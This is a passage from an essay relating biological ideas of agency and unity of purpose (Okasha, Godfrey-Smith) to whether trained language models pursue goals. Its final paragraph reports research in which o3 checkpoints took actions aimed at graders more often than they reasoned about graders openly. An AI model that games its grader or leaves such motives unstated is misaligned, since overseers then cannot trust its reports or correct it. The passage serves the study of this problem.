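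The larger problem is that a type can be the best in its environment without pursuing anything. A bird that always lays four eggs may have the highest fitness in a wood filled with its own kind. If the climate changes and three becomes the best number, it will still lay four. A bird that lays fewer eggs when food is short comes closer to pursuing offspring, because it adjusts its behavior when what would produce them changes. Both may be at an evolutionary rest point, so a biologist cannot tell which kind of bird a type is just from knowing that it is at one.

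A changing environment may even make flexible behavior more likely. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* argues that when the training distribution keeps shifting, models are more likely to learn circuits that are simple and useful across all the distributions. This is the argument about varied tasks applied to variety over time. If the argument holds, training without a fixed objective could produce more general aims than training with one.

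### Organisms as agents

Biologists have long described organisms as if they had goals, saying for instance that a plant "wants" to attract bees. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguished two versions of this habit. One treats the organism as the agent and its traits as strategies for surviving and reproducing. The other treats natural selection as the agent, a "Mother Nature" who chooses among types. This distinction closely matches the one between a trained system that pursues a quantity and a training process that raises it.

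Okasha is more sympathetic to treating organisms as agents, provided they have what he calls unity of purpose. An organism's traits must have evolved because they contribute to a single overall goal. A hawk's eyes, wings and talons, for example, all help it catch prey. If an organism's parts had evolved to serve conflicting ends, no single goal would explain them all.

Genes can break this unity. A gene normally gets into half of an animal's sperm, but some genes disable the sperm that lack them, so nearly all the working sperm carry them. Such a gene can spread even if it makes the animal less fertile. The animal then carries a trait that evolved against its own reproductive interest, so describing the animal as an agent that pursues offspring becomes misleading.

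Another objection is that when an organism's success depends on what others do, evolution may maximize nothing, so "maximizing fitness" does not name a single quantity for the organism to pursue. One reply is that the goal is fitness in the current environment, as at a rest point, but that goal shifts as the population evolves. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith worries more about how such talk affects biologists, warning in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) that stories about agents and their agendas appeal to deep habits of thought and can lead biologists to see purposes that are not there.

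Unity of purpose carries over only partly to trained systems. Gradient descent adjusts all of a network's parameters on the same loss, so one parameter can't normally spread at the expense of the rest as a cheating gene does. But a language model is trained in stages with different objectives. It first learns to predict text, then to imitate good answers, then to earn rewards, and behaviors from each stage can survive into the next. Some methods also pull the same parameters in opposite directions at once. Kuba and colleagues, for example, trained one model both to write hard questions and to answer them. Hitchhiking traits need not serve any of these purposes. So for most language models, a fixed objective in the last stage is not enough to establish unity of purpose.

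The objection about shifting goals applies fully to self-play and to reward models that engineers keep retraining. It is weak when the reward is fixed and verifiable, because the candidate goal at least stays the same.

Godfrey-Smith's warning is, if anything, more pressing for language models, because they talk fluently about goals whether or not the talk reflects what drives their behavior. Engineers can address this in a way that biologists mostly can't, by copying a model, changing one belief and comparing the results. The comparison is useful because a model's own words can be incomplete. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, Højmark and colleagues found that two o3 checkpoints reasoned openly about graders in 30 to 32 percent of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 percent, so at least some of those actions came without any stated reasoning about a grader.
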